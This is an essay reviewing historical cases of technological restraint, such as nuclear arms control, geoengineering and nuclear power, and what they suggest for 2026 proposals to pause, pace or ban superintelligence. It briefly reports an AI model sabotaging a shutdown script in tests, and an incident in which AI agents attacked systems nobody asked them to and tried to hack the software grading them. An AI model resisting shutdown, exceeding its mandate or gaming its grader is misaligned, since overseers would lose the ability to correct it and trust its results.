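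Aguirre's own account of why companies want superhuman AI suggests a more damaging objection. He lists power as a reason, alongside cures for disease and new sources of energy. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, whatever coolant the neighbours use. But anyone who wants an advantage over a rival needs a system better than the rival's, so a deliberately weaker one is no substitute. Aguirre's case is therefore good for medicine and much of business, but weak for the military and commercial competition that drives the race. A cap that bound everyone would remove this problem, but having substitutes is supposed to be a reason to expect countries to accept the cap.

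A fixed cap on training computation would also allow more capable systems over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that trend has held since Aguirre wrote, a system trained at his limit in late 2026 would match one that needed 27 times as much computation in 2023. Its greater ability would make it a better substitute for systems above the cap, but also less safe.

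### Four attempts to control nuclear weapons

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to stop publishing research on fission because he feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. A French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie published anyway, and American journals began to withhold papers only in 1940. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, Grace studied this campaign in 2015 and judged its success limited or ambiguous at best, though it probably contributed to later censorship. Szilard is an odd model for restraint, since he also urged the American government to look into building the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, also covered in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies got through even the security of the Manhattan Project,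 the wartime programme that built the bomb. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and tested its own in 1949. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, argue that the Soviets refused because they believed the plan would make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Others also blame the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, so it is unclear whether a more generous offer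 would have succeeded.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required less. Five countries kept their weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any, and in return could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their declared stocks of uranium and plutonium with audits, seals, cameras and visits, and now monitors more than 700 facilities. This system has had serious gaps. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and the agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

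In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. The treaty probably helped keep the number low, but many of the countries that didn't build nuclear weapons were also relying on American protection.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their arsenals through bilateral treaties. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads under its counting rules, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

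New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) notes that this left the United States and Russia without a limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades, apart from a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the old limits while they negotiated, and no negotiations had begun by December. The Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals.

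Trump wants any new deal to include China. China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

### Why optimists and pessimists cite the same record

States abandoned most of the nuclear weapons programmes in Maas's count, and optimists emphasise this restraint. The world's stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Pessimists emphasise the weapons that remain. The powers that led the arms race never gave up nuclear weapons, and 12,000 warheads are still enough for a catastrophe.

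Whether the nuclear record is encouraging for AI depends on the danger. It is encouraging if the main worry is that terrorists or unstable governments will misuse AI, because keeping the number of developers small would help a great deal. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, restraint by most countries is not enough, and the record is bad. Most of the abandoned nuclear programmes also belonged to countries that were behind in the race, often with a nuclear-armed ally, so they are better evidence that Canada or Japan might forgo building the most powerful AI than that the United States or China would.

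### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

Hatz wanted to know what researchers actually do with such comparisons. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that was mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out pieces that debated the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or simply proposed extending existing law to AI weapons. That left 43 works, which she sorted into four problem areas:

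- **Early development:** how scientists and governments responded to nuclear technology when it was new, including Szilard's campaign and the Baruch Plan.
- **International security:** arms races, deterrence and cooperation between rivals.
- **Institutions and agreements:** the IAEA, arms control treaties and verification.
- **Domestic safety regulation:** rules for power stations, liability for accidents and the reporting of incidents.

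Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can adapt concepts from nuclear strategy. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for example, is a proposal to deter countries from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Failures such as the Baruch Plan are warnings, and bold proposals from the past make it easier to discuss bold ones for AI. Researchers can also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

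This is persuasive, within limits. People who think the analogy is worthless are unlikely to write papers drawing lessons from it, so a review of those papers is bound to find it productive. The analogy may also help generate ideas but be a bad guide to which of them will work.

### A blueprint for tracking chips

The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an unusually detailed attempt to base new rules and institutions on precedents. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft lists the treaties that inspired most of its articles.

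| Precedent | What the draft takes from it |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Inventories, and limits below what countries already have |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | A ban combined with access to peaceful uses |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | A numerical cap, there 150 kilotons for underground tests |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | National laws to make private companies comply |
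| START I (1991) | Declared locations and on-site inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Inspections of suspected violations |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Acting against a new technology early |

AI chips would take the place of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. Like fissile material, the chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and an ambitious programme cannot make much progress without them. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Each country would also give the coalition a register of its chips and update it every 90 days. Inspectors could watch transfers, and even a broken chip would count until officials certified its destruction. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal,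 and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval.

At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the 10²² FLOP threshold and two years to reach the 10²⁴ threshold, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily complete a banned run.

But chips are harder to control than uranium. They are not radioactive, and once a model is trained, anyone who obtains a copy can run it without repeating the training. The computation needed for a given AI ability may also keep falling by two-thirds every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. At that rate, training would become 100 times more efficient in a little over four years, and a small cluster could do in a week what had previously taken it two years. The draft would therefore also ban much research on AI algorithms, and check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. This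 ban may be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, and counting chips would help little with it.

The draft accepts that precedents show only that such measures are feasible, not that they would work here. It also seeks a stricter result than the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. Four countries obtained nuclear weapons outside that treaty, whereas a single superintelligence would defeat the draft's purpose.

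### Can anyone count and cap AI?

Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject this whole approach. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can "count and cap". AI is a general-purpose capability, they argue, and the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. Computing time, trained models and engineering talent do not lend themselves to ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

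They add that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms control agreements, and they expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law. They would rather the United States deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise, and develop AI as quickly as possible.

The category error is less clear than they suggest. Their example would defeat a treaty that tried to separate harmless uses of a model from harmful ones, but the draft agreement limits how models are trained and mostly lets people keep using existing ones. Their own policy also depends on controlling hardware. They think export controls could preserve America's advantage for five to ten years, which would be impossible if nobody could keep track of chips at all. Still, denying a rival most of its chips takes less precision than proving it has hidden none, and it does not require the rival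 to admit inspectors. The smuggling they describe, including a case in Singapore of servers with restricted Nvidia chips, is a problem for both plans.

Supporters of the draft have to show that inspectors could find enough of the chips. They estimate that centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about centres with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They also have to show that governments could enforce a ban on research, and that the United States and China would give each other's inspectors far more access than either allows now.

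Dodge and Hochberg recommend going faster on AI. To support this, they have to show that significant cheating would go undetected and that winning the race would be safe. Their own evidence casts doubt on the second claim. They report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one, and they conclude that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own".

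## When do societies forgo a valuable technology, and does AI fit the pattern?

Companies gave up CFCs once other chemicals could do the same job, and many countries that went without nuclear weapons relied on an ally's. A more informative precedent for AI would be a technology that someone could have built and profited from but gave up for the sake of other people. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, calls this a "resisted technological temptation".

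### How AI Impacts chose its cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. The project examines when ethical concerns, or risks to people with no recourse, can outweigh a large and concrete incentive. It also covers risks that the decision-maker does not believe in, which matters for AI because a society might need to stop a developer who sees no danger.

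The researchers look for candidate cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one and record how much value people gave up and why. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but like Grace's 2022 list, the collection can't provide a base rate.

AI Impacts' public list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has not changed since October 2023 and contains three cases that Jeffrey Heninger investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials for vaccines. It also lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as plausible cases, but nobody at AI Impacts has investigated them, so the project adds little on the precedents people cite most. Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from Heninger's work in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), but warned that he sounded somewhat more confident in it than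 he was.

### Heninger's three cases

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet to counteract climate change. The most discussed version would put particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and, by mid-century, bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year.

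Opponents of geoengineering prevented its use by blocking research. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists still opposed the idea. Their reports for the UN's climate panel did not recommend experiments, and government funders seem to have followed those reports. When researchers proposed outdoor tests, environmental groups persuaded advisory committees and governments to reject them. Heninger counts two attempts after 2010, neither of which went ahead. Large countries then declined to use a method that nobody had shown to be safe.

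This restraint has weakened a little. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports that a start-up called Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022, without waiting for a research programme. Still, Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) counted only a handful of small outdoor experiments of any kind.

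Some countries rely on nuclear power while others forgo it. France generates about 70% of its electricity from it, while Italy has generated none since 1990. According to Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023), American opponents won local fights but never defeated the industry nationally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission hurt the industry more by tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists planned this or whether the regulator had little reason to care if anyone built a plant.

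He estimates the American loss by supposing that nuclear power replaced a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. He reckons that under better rules it could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, saving $16 billion a year. Replacing coal would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, it would prevent only about 2,000 deaths a year, and the direct financial saving would be marginal. This small advantage over gas partly supports Barnett and colleagues, who argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because fossil fuels were nearly as good.

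In Germany and Italy, politicians and voters openly decided to give up nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close Germany's remaining reactors. A study Heninger cites estimates that closing half of them cost $3.4 billion and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, while the benefit of avoiding waste and the risk of accidents was worth $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to restart it.

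In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Nobody ran one for a Covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Medical ethics discouraged such trials, and institutional review boards, which approve research on people, enforced those ethics. Estimates of the loss are rough guesses, since they concern a vaccine programme that never happened. The AI Impacts list puts it at $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Korzekwa gives a vaguer estimate of more than a month's delay, "many thousands of lives" and billions or trillions of dollars.

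### What held people back

Korzekwa thinks social norms were a strong influence, especially when regulation backed them. He suspects that if Pfizer had broken the rules by infecting volunteers, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived as a company. The threat of a fine alone would hardly explain why firms passed up so much. But norms are mostly local, which is why France built reactors while Italy closed them.

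Scientists can spread a norm across borders, particularly in a young field where a few people have most of the influence. For example, a small scientific community maintained the taboo on geoengineering until one eminent member ended it.

People also remember accidents and scandals for a long time. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa can't tell how much such events change people's minds and how much they just give existing opponents a good argument.

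Regulators' incentives favor rejection. People blame them for approvals that go wrong, give them little credit for approvals that go well, and rarely hold them to account for turning down something good. A review board that blocked a life-saving trial, for example, would probably never hear from the people the trial would have saved.

Finally, limits on use can slow a technology's development. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when opposition and regulation cut the number of plants and the chance to experiment with small ones. Plants stayed expensive, which gave power companies another reason not to build them.

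### Who would have gained?

Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the cases is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technologies. Their value to society as a whole is enormous, but no single actor could have captured most of it. He thinks the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

| Case | Estimated value to society | What a likely actor stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
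| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power in the US, replacing coal | $16 billion in cheaper electricity, $30 billion in avoided climate damage and 20,000 lives a year | At most the $16 billion, shared with customers |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Unclear, since an earlier launch might not have raised a company's sales much |

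The details of the geoengineering case strengthen the doubt. Heninger considered whether a coastal city might act alone and found that sea walls would cost it no more than geoengineering. An oil company might want to protect its market, but it would gain little after paying for the project and could face a backlash. Only large countries had a clear incentive, and even they had little reason to hurry because, as Korzekwa notes, the method works within months or years and the damage from warming is not yet very great. The cases are therefore decent evidence that societies will forgo large benefits spread over many people, but much weaker evidence that a company will forgo very large profits.

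### Does AI meet the same conditions?

AI looks quite different in how easily its value can be captured. Korzekwa expected this to be easier than for nuclear power or geoengineering, and later events have confirmed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, has made a profit for two consecutive quarters and claims a potential market worth $30 trillion. That figure is a pitch to investors, and competition may pass much of the value on to customers. But even a thousandth of it would be $30 billion, about three times what Heninger thinks a large country would gain from a year of geoengineering.

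AI research is also too mature for a taboo. Geoengineers who published one or two papers a year were easy to discourage, whereas AI already had a large body of research in 2023 and many people had staked their careers on it. Limits on use may also be less effective for AI, because a company can learn a great deal from a model it never releases, whereas a reactor designer learns little from a plant that nobody builds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. A regulator who controlled only what companies sell would not control this internal use.

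A third difference is that AI development is harder for outsiders to see. Neighbours notice a nuclear power station long before it starts operating. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, so it is harder to write rules and to shame those who break them. Registers of chips, like those in the 2025 draft agreement, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

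Restraint may also need to be more complete for AI than for nuclear power. Someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so every cancelled station helps. Nuclear regulation has been uneven, with Germany closing its reactors while France relies on them for most of its electricity. If one AI system could endanger everyone, regulation that worked only that well would not be good enough.

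AI fits the pattern best in that it has already had a memorable accident. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. No one was hurt and the damage was small, but the Fukushima accident ended nuclear power in Germany even though the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from its radiation. The public's response to an accident is hard to steer, though. Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but many people concluded from it that there should be no reactors at all.

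### Different kinds of AI have different precedents

These comparisons depend on what AI turns out to be like. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. He asked what resources each technology required, who used it, how dangerous it was and whether there was anything physical to control.

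He suggests that if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, something like the international nuclear regime may suit it. If it poses little risk, the looser governance of the internet may be enough. If it is dangerous but widely accessible, the better model is genetic engineering, which relies on shared professional norms. He advises caution about copying the governance of encryption, and he finds that rules for things without physical form are far harder to enforce.

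A single AI system can move from the first of these conditions to the third once someone copies the trained model. The nuclear precedent therefore best fits the training of the largest models and becomes less apt as copies spread. Vermeer also stresses that lasting governance needs a consensus on norms, which is what the AI debate most obviously lacks.

### Was the restraint wise, and could people undo it?

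Some of this restraint was probably a mistake. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that challenge trials would have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The risk to volunteers might have been small. According to Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science*, a review of past challenge trials found that 0.2% of volunteers had serious adverse events and none died, although trials of familiar diseases were an imperfect guide to the risks of a new virus in 2020. Korzekwa himself calls public support for the present nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken".

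The value of geoengineering is more disputed. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies, and questions whether even research is wise. If that is right, people gave up far less than the trillions Heninger estimates.

The objection doesn't refute the existence proof, since a society that can forgo a safe and useful technology can presumably forgo a dangerous one. But it weakens any argument that past restraint shows good judgement, because the same fear of blame and vivid memories seem to have worked against technologies whether or not they were very dangerous.

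Mistaken restraint matters more if it is hard to reverse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, argues that AI progress depends on self-reinforcing investment and that investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long collapse in funding and interest. The writer thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Barnett had earlier argued, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, that governments would keep extending a pause because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. He also feared that ending the pause could be dangerous, because companies would suddenly apply all the computing power that had built up in the meantime.

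Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that if AI were stopped, there is little risk that people would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since they are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire's refusal to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

The historical cases give both sides some support. For 35 years after 1978, American companies started almost no reactors that they went on to finish, and Italian voters rejected their country's one serious attempt to revive nuclear power. But geoengineering research grew more than twentyfold within a few years of Crutzen's intervention, and biologists resumed recombinant DNA work as soon as they had rules. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) names technology firms among the main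 backers of a nuclear revival in the United States, because they want electricity for data centres. A halt can therefore last for decades and still end, so Grace could be right about civilisation even if wolajacy is right about most people now alive.

If a pause would scare off investors for a generation, as wolajacy argues, then a pause could work. That is a reason to be less sure that AI is inevitable.

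### The proposals of 2026

The people now proposing to slow AI make surprisingly little use of this history. In March, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) made the case for "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, wants to build this ability even if nobody needs it yet. When introducing the argument, he claims that, given enough political will, there are "many precedents" for effort on the necessary scale, but he names none at that point. His reasons are mostly about AI itself. He thinks governments could restrain access to chips more easily than research on algorithms, a difficulty the 2025 draft agreement also faces. He also worries that an international regime could concentrate power or give authoritarian states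 an advantage.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on standards and limits, and finally democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. As a precedent for the first step, Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

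Bank supervision is a model for verification, but it offers little evidence about whether a society will give up a valuable technology. It is also stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, since a bank supervisor answers to a regulator with legal powers, while Anthropic's evaluators came at the company's invitation. Amodei does want governments to require the same of other companies. Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself at all, especially when the proposal comes from the head of the company that is winning. Critics of Asilomar made much the same complaint about biologists.

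In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. None of these is historical, and only the first bears on feasibility. He asks instead for legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one. This would at least address the weakness of controls on sales, because the rule would apply inside the company.

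Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), which relies on modelling rather than precedents. His group projects that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. Lifland thinks safety will take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Rodriguez and Cox describe one version of the joint slowdown, in which a verified deal between the two countries puts off superintelligence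 until 2040.

Others disagree about whether one company should stop first. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against stopping alone to raise awareness with no plan for what happens if rivals carry on. He would prefer the most careful companies to stay ahead and, if there is no global pause, to use their lead for safety research at the last moment. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company could pause on the condition that others follow, and resume if they don't. The 1974 call for a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is a fair precedent for Irving's plan, since a small group offered to stop and the rest of the field joined in, although those biologists had far less money at stake.

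The most far-reaching demand is for a ban on superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would impose one. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In Germany and Italy, by contrast, the decisive votes against nuclear power came after the accidents.
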